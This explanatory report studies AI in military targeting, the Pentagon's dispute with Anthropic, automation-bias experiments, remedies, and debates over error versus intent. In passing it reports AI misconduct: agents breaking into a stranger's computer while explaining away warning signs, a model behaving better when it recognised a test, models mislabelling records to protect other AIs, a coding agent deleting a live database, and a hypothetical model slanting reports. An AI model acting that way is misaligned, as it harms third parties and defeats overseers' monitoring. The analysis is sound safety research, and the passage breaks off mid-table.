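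The government has a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a commander needs to know that a tool will keep working during a battle. But the government's promise to obey the law is weak because no American statute specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the main safeguard, Directive 3000.09, is a policy that the administration has already ordered the Pentagon to rewrite. If the Pentagon really had no interest in the two uses, it would also have lost little by agreeing to exclude them.

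OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or policy requires human control. OpenAI said the agreement would hold the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing. But the 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a human to approve each attack, so the clause may prohibit very little.

Two courts, applying different laws, reached opposite results on the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court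 to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in mid-November that the appeals ruling still stood.

Neither ruling decides whether AI is fit to control a weapon. The appeals court's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, because every company that trains and updates a model can influence it. Anthropic differed in that it had openly refused some uses, and the California court treated that refusal as protected speech.

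### Which objections survive better machines

An objection based on unreliability weakens as systems improve. If a drone mistakes civilians for soldiers ten times as often as a trained soldier does, that is reason enough to keep it out of war, but if it makes the mistake a tenth as often, the same reasoning supports using it. Anthropic's condition on weapons therefore needs new evidence for each generation of models. The 2026 break-ins involving its own models provided some, because a model that sees signs that a company is real and explains them away is not ready to decide whether a house is empty.

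Reliability is also harder to establish in war than in a hospital or on a road, because the enemy keeps changing the conditions. A drone that recognises tanks almost perfectly in tests may fail once the enemy disguises its tanks as buses. The objection about reliability may therefore last longer than progress on ordinary benchmarks suggests, though testing could in principle settle it.

The objection from dignity is that it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die. Better performance would not resolve this objection, because the machine would still be making the decision even when it identified the right person.

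Accountability may become harder to establish as weapons become more reliable. A commander who knows that a weapon fails once in 100 attacks may be reckless to use it without safeguards. If a weapon fails once in a million attacks, each resulting death is more likely to look like an unforeseeable accident. There would be far fewer such deaths, which matters a great deal, but the families would be less likely to find anyone to hold responsible. Some decisions also have no correct answer. A sensor can help count the people in a building, but somebody has to take responsibility for deciding how many deaths the target justifies.

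The danger that autonomous weapons will be abused grows as they become more reliable. Unreliable drones are of little use to a dictator because they may break down or attack his supporters, while reliable ones would carry out his orders without soldiers who might refuse. Testing requirements like those in Directive 3000.09 would make such weapons better at following orders, so protection against the person giving the orders has to come from elsewhere, such as courts, legislatures or a rule that several people must consent.

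## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The remedies that would have helped in each case depend on whether the harm came from error, recklessness or intent. The table's entries for Lavender and the Chinese ship rely mainly on anonymous sources.

| Case | Formal authority | Authority in practice | First failure | Who knew | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear false alarms, 1979–83 (automation) | National leaders | Duty officers who judged the alarm | Test data, a bad chip, sunlight on clouds | Petrov distrusted the new satellites | Error, caught in time |
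| Patriot, 2003 (automation) | Crews and commanders | People who set the criteria; software in automatic mode | Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles | The Army had seen identification fail in exercises | Crews: error. Army: negligence |
| Uber, 2018 (AI with hand-written rules) | The operator | Software, until the last second | No recognition that a pedestrian was crossing | Uber knew that operators used phones | Operator: recklessness, by her plea. Uber: negligence at least |
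| Robodebt, 2015–19 (automation) | Officials and ministers | The averaging formula | An unlawful rule | Government lawyers from 2014, senior officials later | Negligence, then recklessness, with deliberate deception by two officials |
| Lavender, from 2023 (AI) | Officers approving strikes | The list and its threshold, in some units | Civilians marked as militants | The military had measured the error rate | Wrong names: error. Relying on the list: recklessness or worse. Bystanders: deaths knowingly accepted |
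| Minab, 2026 (AI's role in dispute) | US Central Command | An old database entry | A school listed as part of a base | An analyst in 2019; agency leaders reportedly knew that records were old | Negligence, with recklessness suspected |
| Chinese ship, 2026 (AI) | Commanders | A chatbot's answer, until a late check | Misidentified cargo | Nobody, as far as is public | Error, with negligence by the military |
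| AI agents, 2026 (AI) | Developers and their testing firm | The agents | An open internet connection | The testers did not; one model described the signs | Testers: negligence. That model: recklessness in a looser sense |

All these cases became public through inquiries, leaks or company disclosures, so the table can't show how common each verdict is.

The cases differ greatly in how quickly the organisation was harmed by its own mistake, and organisations are slow to correct mistakes that harm only outsiders. Patriot killed allied airmen, and by Hawley's account commanders changed their procedures within ten days. Robodebt's false debts looked like savings in the budget, so the error made the scheme seem more successful, and it ran for more than four years. Lavender's mistakes would have been even harder to notice if, as officers said, the military had stopped checking who died in strikes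 on junior targets.

### Shared failure modes

*AI Accidents*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre (Arnold and Toner, 2021), sorts the technical causes into three groups. A robustness failure happens when unusual input makes a system malfunction. A specification failure happens when the system pursues something subtly different from what people wanted. An assurance failure happens when people cannot properly monitor or control the system while it runs. These groups fit simple automation as well as AI, but they leave out much of what went wrong in the organisations around the machines.

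Stale data is dangerous because an old database entry usually looks just like a new one. If 2 per cent of the buildings on a target list change their use each year and nobody updates the entries, about 18 per cent of the entries will be wrong after ten years. This is how a database could still list a school as part of a naval base. Missing data can mislead in a similar way. A Patriot battery without the codes for the unencrypted identification signal could not receive a friendly reply in that mode, so the lack of a reply was weaker evidence of a hostile aircraft than it seemed.

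Systems also fail in conditions their designers did not anticipate. A learned system fits patterns in its training data, which may not hold elsewhere. Hand-written rules have the same weakness. Patriot's automatic mode used logic meant for the edge of space, and Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Two of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios closely resemble real false alarms from the Cold War. In one, a missile-defence system mistakes an unusual glare for missile launches, as Soviet satellites did in 1983. In the other, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a live feed, as happened at NORAD in 1979, and power-station software responds by causing a blackout. Both invented systems act without waiting for a person, whereas the real alarms went to officers who had time to question them.

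A badly specified objective usually starts with a measurable substitute for what people want. Robodebt's designers wanted to find hidden income but measured the gap between reported earnings and a yearly average. Arnold and Toner give the example of software that runs power stations for profit during a heatwave and wrecks the turbines because its formula leaves out wear. The AI agents in the 2026 tests had the goal of finding hidden information, and breaking into a stranger's computer could look like progress towards it. Organisations can make this mistake without software. If commanders judge a targeting unit by how many targets it produces, lowering the threshold counts as an improvement.

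When a system looks for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it seldom errs, as the Patriot figures showed. Staff can then either trust the alarms and act on many false ones, or discount them and miss a real one. Making the system less sensitive or slower to act only trades one kind of mistake for the other, as with Uber's one-second delay. Reducing both kinds requires better evidence, such as a second sensor that fails for different reasons.

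Some reviews are too short to find anything. Checking Lavender's 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but 18,500 hours at half an hour each, or roughly ten people working full-time for a year. An organisation that sets aside only 206 hours has decided in advance that the review will find little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, doubt that Lavender's reviews were this short and think the military's use of it reflected how much confidence its commanders required. If they are right, the commanders' standard is more at fault than hurried reviewers.

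Warnings can fail to reach the person who decides even when nobody hides them. The analyst who noticed the Minab school recorded it in a tool with no link to the target database. Hawley's 1992 warning about automated air defence reached people who could have acted on it, but it changed nothing. Better channels would help in cases like these, but they would have helped much less with Robodebt, because the officials who withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman had a reason to hide it and also controlled the channel.

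Adding reviewers can make things worse if each relies on the others. Four people who each independently catch half of all mistakes let through one in 16. If each relaxes because three colleagues are also checking, and so catches only a tenth, about 66 per cent get through, compared with 50 per cent for one careful reviewer. Dividing the work this way also makes it hard to prove that any one person was reckless, as with Robodebt.

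### Experiments on human review

In nearly every case, a person was supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Researchers have measured how well people do this by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong.

In the largest such study of a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described its source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

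How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of it, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. These rates measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them, because changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The rate also varied with skill at the task, from more than 25 per cent among people who had got every practice question wrong to 18 per cent among those who had got them all right.

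Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people under 26 from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong on the easier questions, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the civilians in 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice was well tested. These results are encouraging, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the difference may come from who becomes a cadet rather than from the training.

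Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The trial counts cast doubt on this. Each civilian had five easy rounds, and an AI gave the advice in about 45 per cent of all rounds, so there were roughly 1,580 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 1,592 trials, so it apparently includes those where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as rejecting correct advice. The same problem probably understates the cadets' performance, because they were better at the task and so had more correct first answers that wrong AI advice could lead them to change.

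Doctors have done worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3 per cent over all six cases, against 84.9 per cent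 for the others. If they also averaged 84.9 per cent on the three cases without planted errors, they averaged only about 62 per cent on the other three. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Their three experiments involved more than 1,300 people, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Access to the chatbot also made people more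 confident, even though about half its answers were wrong.

| People and task | Accuracy without AI | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | Not given | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | Not given | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | Not given | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| General participants, reasoning puzzles | 46% | 71% | 31% |

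The puzzle results show how a rise in average accuracy can hide the harm done by wrong advice. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 15, so a chatbot that is right only half the time still raises average accuracy from 46 to 51 per cent. Any chatbot that is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time would raise the average. An organisation that looked only at the average would conclude that its staff and AI worked well together. That may be a fair conclusion for sorting invoices, where errors in either direction cost about the same, but it is a poor one for air strikes, because later correct strikes do not make up for hitting a school.

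### When people do catch errors

People are better at catching mistakes they can see than mistakes that take further knowledge to recognise. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Lavender's reviewers could likewise notice that a target had a woman's name, but they could not tell that the person carrying a phone had borrowed it.

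Participants who had to type in a correction for each figure they rejected flagged fewer mistakes, apparently to save effort. They also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same, at 68 per cent against 66. Where a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong rejection, as in targeting, rejecting should take no more work than approving.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct suggestions. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The employees most eager to use a system may therefore be the worst at checking it.

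The evidence on rewards is mixed. In Beck and colleagues' study, a bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference. Shaw and Nave combined rewards with immediate feedback on every answer, and people overrode wrong advice far more often, although wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. The feedback may have made the difference, but the payments also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies. Reviewers in the real cases seldom had feedback. For example, a benefits officer who never hears from a recipient cannot tell whether the debt was false.

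Expertise helps prevent automation bias in some studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their normal work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the problem. But the mammogram experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because its participants were radiologists doing something close to their normal work.

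In another trial, real patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a computer program could not reliably distinguish notes doctors wrote with the chatbot's help from notes doctors wrote without it. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. The trial does not show whether they would have noticed a serious mistake, because the researchers planted none. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

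A more reliable machine can also make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system errs in 10 per cent of cases and its reviewers catch half of the errors, so 5 per cent of cases get through with an error. A better system errs in only 2 per cent of cases, but its reviewers are less careful and catch only a tenth of the errors, so 1.8 per cent get through. The better system is still much safer, but its reviewers now contribute almost nothing, and an organisation can't rely on them to stop an unusual failure.

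### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any objection by saying a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that human instead of the people who bought or built the system.

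Several of the cases fit Green's argument. Robodebt's managers restored a manual step in 2017, but staff kept applying the same wrong formula. After the Uber crash, only the operator was convicted. Green also said that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that with military AI, too, human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

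Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision and produce evidence that any human review it plans works. The public could then examine and reject the proposal before the agency adopted the system.

Defenders of human review can point to the West Point cadets and to the experts who did better on familiar work. People also stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship and recognised the false nuclear alarms. A check that catches one mistake in ten is better than no check, provided nobody becomes less careful because of it. Green's proposal is compatible with most of these points. Humans would stay in the process, but agencies would test their reviewers instead of assuming that they are effective. An agency with reviewers as good as the cadets would only need to show that they perform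 that well.

A harder objection is that institutions fail too. Cabinet approved Robodebt because officials had misled it, and the Ombudsman, also misled, later reported that the scheme complied with the law. Officials would have found it harder to mislead the public, since anyone who knew the formula could have checked it. But the military will not publish its targeting software for comment, so Green's remedy is more practical for welfare programs than for military targeting.

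Institutions also approve a system before it handles its hardest cases, so someone still has to notice when a recipient's circumstances are ones the designers never considered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions for the person in that role to have real control. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. Neither condition is met when a clerk may only approve a calculation.

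Green is right that a human's presence proves nothing and that agencies should have to show their reviewers can find mistakes. Kahn and colleagues, who are more hopeful about human judgement, accept part of his case. They note that if standing orders tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not the soldiers' psychology. But the success of human review varies so much with the task, the time allowed and the information on the screen that the evidence does not support treating it as useless.

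### Which remedies work against error, intent or both

| Remedy | Against error | Against intent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | Yes | No | Data goes out of date again |
| Realistic testing | Yes | No | Finds only the problems that testers think to try |
| Limits on who may use a system | Little | Yes | Does not stop an authorised user |
| Criminal liability | Little | Yes, and against recklessness | Needs proof of what one person knew |
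| Independent checks | Yes, with separate evidence | Yes, if the checker has a separate boss | Takes time |
| Logs that users cannot alter | Yes | Yes | Somebody has to read them |
| Power to stop the system | Yes | Yes, if the person who uses it is safe from punishment | Needs time and attention |
| Published inquiries | Yes | Yes | Come after the harm |

Arnold and Toner recommend sharing information about accidents and near misses, paying for safety research, developing standards and tests, and cooperating internationally. These are sensible measures against error. A current map might have saved the school in Minab, and a test with a pedestrian in the middle of the block could have exposed the fault in Uber's software. But accurate maps and well-tested software would also help someone who wants to kill civilians.

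Limits on who may use a system, such as passwords, keep out saboteurs but don't prevent errors such as a bad formula. Restricting what the system itself can access does reduce accidental harm. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which it could not have done without access to it.

Criminal law can deter people who know what they are doing, but it has little effect on honest mistakes because the people making them don't realise it. It may make errors harder to fix if staff hide near misses for fear of prosecution. In the Robodebt investigations, finding out what had happened also partly conflicted with punishing those responsible, because the National Anti-Corruption Commission obtained key admissions that a criminal court could not use.

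An independent check against error needs evidence from a separate source, which the Patriot units that agreed about Lieutenant White's jet did not have. A second radar will not restrain a general who wants a massacre, so an independent check against intent needs a person whom the wrongdoer cannot command or dismiss. Even an honest judge who sees only the original radar picture will repeat any error in it. A rule that two people must approve a decision can therefore fail against both error and intent if both people look at the same screen and report to the same officer.

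Organisations can measure whether a review works by planting mistakes in it. Airport security software does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. A targeting unit could add 100 false names to its reviewers' list, with a safeguard that removes them before anyone can act on them. If the reviewers caught 31, their true success rate would probably be between 23 and 41 per cent, too low for anyone to call the review reliable. The exercise would also give reviewers feedback they normally lack. It would expose a commander who ordered them to approve everything only if the results went to someone outside his control.

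Logs help with both error and intent because the same record can show when a sensor failed and who lowered a threshold. But they are useful only if the reader looks at the actions apart from the explanations given for them. The monitor Anthropic ran on Mythos 5's break-in flagged far more of the model's actions after Anthropic removed the model's explanations. Investigators of human wrongdoing have the same reason to look at what officials did before reading their explanations.

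The power to stop a system does little good unless someone can use it in time. Uber's operator had a brake pedal but was not watching the road. Opus 4.6 tried to end its own exercise, but a configuration error had disabled the command. When the harm is ordered deliberately, the person who can stop the system also needs protection from punishment, because an officer who expects a court martial for halting an unlawful strike will probably let it go ahead.

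Published inquiries can correct a false explanation, although they come too late for the victims. The NTSB's report on the Uber crash gave the timing of each software decision and traced the operator's inattention to the company's choices, so other developers could check their own cars for the same faults. The Royal Commission into Robodebt exposed deception that the Ombudsman had missed. The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab, so outsiders cannot tell whether the planners needed a better database or ignored the warnings they had.

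## Whether error or intent is the greater danger

People who study AI risk disagree about which danger should come first when a research budget could go towards better testing or catching saboteurs. Some worry most about ordinary failures and everyday misuse, some about capable systems with the wrong goals, and some about people who mean harm. Others think these categories hide the causes of the danger. Part of the disagreement arises because some ask which failures hurt people most often, while others ask which could hurt the most people at once, and the answers may differ.

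### Ordinary failures and everyday misuse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for concentrating on ordinary harms in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, may transform society, but over decades, because hospitals, banks and governments are slow to change how they work. That would give people time to find and correct problems.

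They argue that the best defences against misuse lie outside the model. A chatbot that writes a friendly email with an attachment cannot tell whether the sender is a colleague or a thief, but the recipient's email filter can scan the attachment.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks it discusses. It argues that companies will not give a system important decisions until it has proved itself on minor ones, and that a system that followed instructions in absurd ways would fail that trial. Such trials work well against clumsy systems but less well against a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in the blackmail experiments. Institutions also don't always wait for proof. The American military had no common standard for checking AI output when a chatbot's answer sent aircraft towards a Chinese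 ship.

Besides error and misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about slower harms, such as inequality and mass surveillance. They think these matter more than sudden catastrophes if they are right about the pace of change. In November 2025 they also wrote an article with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly escapes human control. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems.

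Research on workplaces supports the focus on mundane failures. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) compared the AI systems in 214 incidents with what workers doing the same tasks wanted. They traced about 83 per cent of the incidents to a mismatch, such as an imaginative system where workers wanted a practical one. They call this "misalignment", but they do not mean that a system pursued its own goals. They relied on a language model's reading of news reports, which is weak evidence of what caused each incident.

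### Capable systems with the wrong goals

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI researchers have been building the wrong kind of machine. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes their standard approach as giving a machine an objective and making the machine good at achieving it. People cannot write down everything they care about, so a capable enough machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

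Russell's remedy is a machine that is uncertain about what people want. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −15. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 2.5 on average. If the owner knows which case it is and can switch the machine off, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7, because the owner blocks the bad case. The machine therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. But if the owner makes the wrong call 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 2.4, and the machine does slightly better by ignoring the owner. Human reviewers have made mistakes at that rate in some experiments, so the remedy depends on people being good judges.

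Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, explain that good behaviour does not reassure people who share Russell's worry, because a system with a goal that people would reject has an incentive to hide it until nobody can interfere. They also note that other researchers disagree sharply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote in 2023 that the size of the alignment problem had been "ridiculously overblown".

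Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become less consistent over longer reasoning, which is some evidence against the idea of a machine steadily pursuing one wrong goal. In the experiments where models mislabelled records to protect other AIs, the errors depended on what the labels would be used for, which is evidence for it.

### People who mean harm

A third group thinks the most dangerous goals are those of people who already want to cause harm. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues warned that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a technology ever makes mass killing easy, a few people willing to use it would be enough to cause a catastrophe. One willing person in ten million would amount to about 800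 people worldwide.

Incompetence has often protected the public from people who intend harm. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it had used a strain meant for animal vaccines, and nobody died. A good scientific adviser might have spotted the problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a less extreme example, in which a small hacking group would abandon an attack because it does not know the target's software. An AI system that explains the software and interprets its logs may give the group enough help to succeed, even if each answer is acceptable by itself.

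Reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks are rising quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, grades each case by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Some of the rise may come from security firms looking harder for AI, and 201 of the 289 cases rest on a single independent publisher. The table also counts attacks without measuring the damage they caused. It is good evidence that criminals are using AI for more of their work, but not that they are close to causing a catastrophe.

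### Incentives and institutions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that "accident" and "misuse" both describe only the last step before the harm. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off. Some historians think railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, even though the trains worked and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country track another's nuclear submarines. The second country might then feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

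Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such risks structural, in much the sense of Google DeepMind's later category. Their main example is the Uber crash, which they blame on engineers who had switched off emergency braking to impress a new chief executive. They wrote nine months before the NTSB published its findings, which give technical faults a larger role. The crash is also a poor example of structural risk, because one company could probably have prevented it by keeping a second person in the car. But the NTSB traced the failures to Uber's safety culture, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right to look for causes outside the technology.

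In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) applies the argument to human extinction. He thinks most of the risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, and calling it misuse suggests a villain. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, he writes, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Under the *Model Penal Code*, much of this would count as recklessness. Adding that category answers part of Krueger's complaint, but it still focuses on the reckless person rather than the competition that rewards recklessness.

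A single outcome can involve misuse, misalignment and error. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines Bob, who buys an AI strategist that will save his business, even though he suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years. If they do take control, Bob knowingly chose that outcome, which sounds like misuse. The systems were pursuing it, which is misalignment. The legislators who left the choice to people like Bob made a mistake.

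Harm can arise even when every system does exactly what its user wants. Großmann points out that if thousands of people use AI to write legitimate comments on a proposed law, they can overwhelm an office that relied on the effort of writing comments to limit their number.

Several readers defended the categories in the comments on Krueger's post. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's four categories, replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, said newcomers tend to assume that any AI catastrophe must involve a villain, so he needs a word for disasters nobody wanted. Another reader made a comparison with gun deaths, which have different remedies depending on their cause. Better safety rules can stop an actor firing a real gun that he took for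 a prop, security can stop a school shooting, and diplomacy can prevent a war.

Krueger conceded that the distinction may help in a few contexts but said that AI is very unlike guns. His critics are more convincing about remedies, since better data does not stop a saboteur. Krueger's argument about blame is stronger, because when a company skips a safety test to beat a rival, competition causes the behaviour but the company also chooses it.

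### What greater capability does

People who fear error and people who fear wrong goals can want opposite things from the same research. In Jha and colleagues' terms, a more capable system should do less harm through incompetence but may do more through misdirected competence. For example, researchers worried about misinformation want chatbots to make up fewer facts, but those worried about an AI takeover may object because a model with a better grasp of the facts could also be better at deceiving people.

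Suppose a navy uses a language model to write 1,000 intelligence reports. The model's training accidentally rewarded reports that lead to action, so the model deliberately slants 20 of the 1,000 to make ships look dangerous. The navy then replaces it with a stronger model that has the same flaw.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes that reach commanders | 50 | 5 |
| Slanted reports that reviewers catch | 18 | 2 |
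| Slanted reports that reach commanders | 2 | 18 |
| All misleading reports that reach commanders | 52 | 23 |

The stronger model makes fewer mistakes and would be better if not for the flaw in training, but its slanted reports are more convincing. If every misleading report does the same damage, the navy is much better off with the stronger model. If a slanted report does more than about 2.8 times as much damage as an honest mistake, the navy is worse off with it. Slanted reports could be that damaging because they all push commanders towards an attack, whereas honest mistakes sometimes make a dangerous ship look harmless.

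The claim therefore holds only under certain conditions, and results from real models complicate it further. Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made up facts more often than GPT-4.5 on one test, although OpenAI had trained them to be better at problems such as mathematics. A newer model can also behave better than the one it replaces, as Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's simulations.

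### What incident databases count

An undated tally by the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, lists 560 incidents as unintentional (57 per cent), 416 as intentional (42 per cent) and 12 as other. Error may not keep this lead. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies incidents from the same database, the share that someone caused intentionally has been rising, while the share caused by unreliable systems fell between 2021 and 2025. Fraud and targeted manipulation account for a growing share, and about half of recent incidents involve systems that generate images, video or voices.

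Incident totals depend heavily on how an incident is defined. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. In September, Marcus's *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026) relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of which had caused no known real-world harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says researchers have not settled whether to count near misses, or whether a failure that happens 100 times is one incident or 100.

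"Intended use" is also different from intent. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) classifies 1,901 incidents by whether people used each system for its evident purpose. By that rule, bystander deaths caused by a targeting system that worked as its owners wished would count as harm from intended use, while fraud committed with a voice generator would count as misuse.

A language model classifies the incidents in the MIT tracker. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* says that the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but advises treating trends as indicative. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes one pilot that compared models with two experts on only ten incidents.

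### Why the counts say little about catastrophes

Errors are easier to find than well-hidden crimes. People wrongly refused a loan by a faulty system have a reason to complain, but a thief has a reason to hide how he used AI. A model with a hidden goal would be harder still to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that sudden, newsworthy events are reported more often than slow or private harm. Some errors are missed too. People who received false Robodebt notices, for example, often did not know that the calculation was wrong.

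A count also gives every incident the same weight, whether it is an embarrassing chatbot reply or the bombing of a school. An event with a 1 per cent chance each year of killing a million people causes 10,000 deaths a year on average, even though most years pass without any.

A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is close to zero. If the true risk were 5 per cent a year, there would still be an 81 per cent chance of four years without one. The systems are also changing, so even a long record would mostly cover models that companies no longer use.

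Near misses are more informative about rare disasters. The nuclear false alarms killed nobody, but they showed how a war could start by mistake. AI companies have begun to publish similar cases. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, along with a system for reporting them (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

### What 272 experts expected

When records are sparse, researchers can ask specialists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe,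 meant more than a million deaths, losses above US$100 billion or comparable damage to something less measurable, such as democracy.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new safeguards | Chance with practical, affordable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
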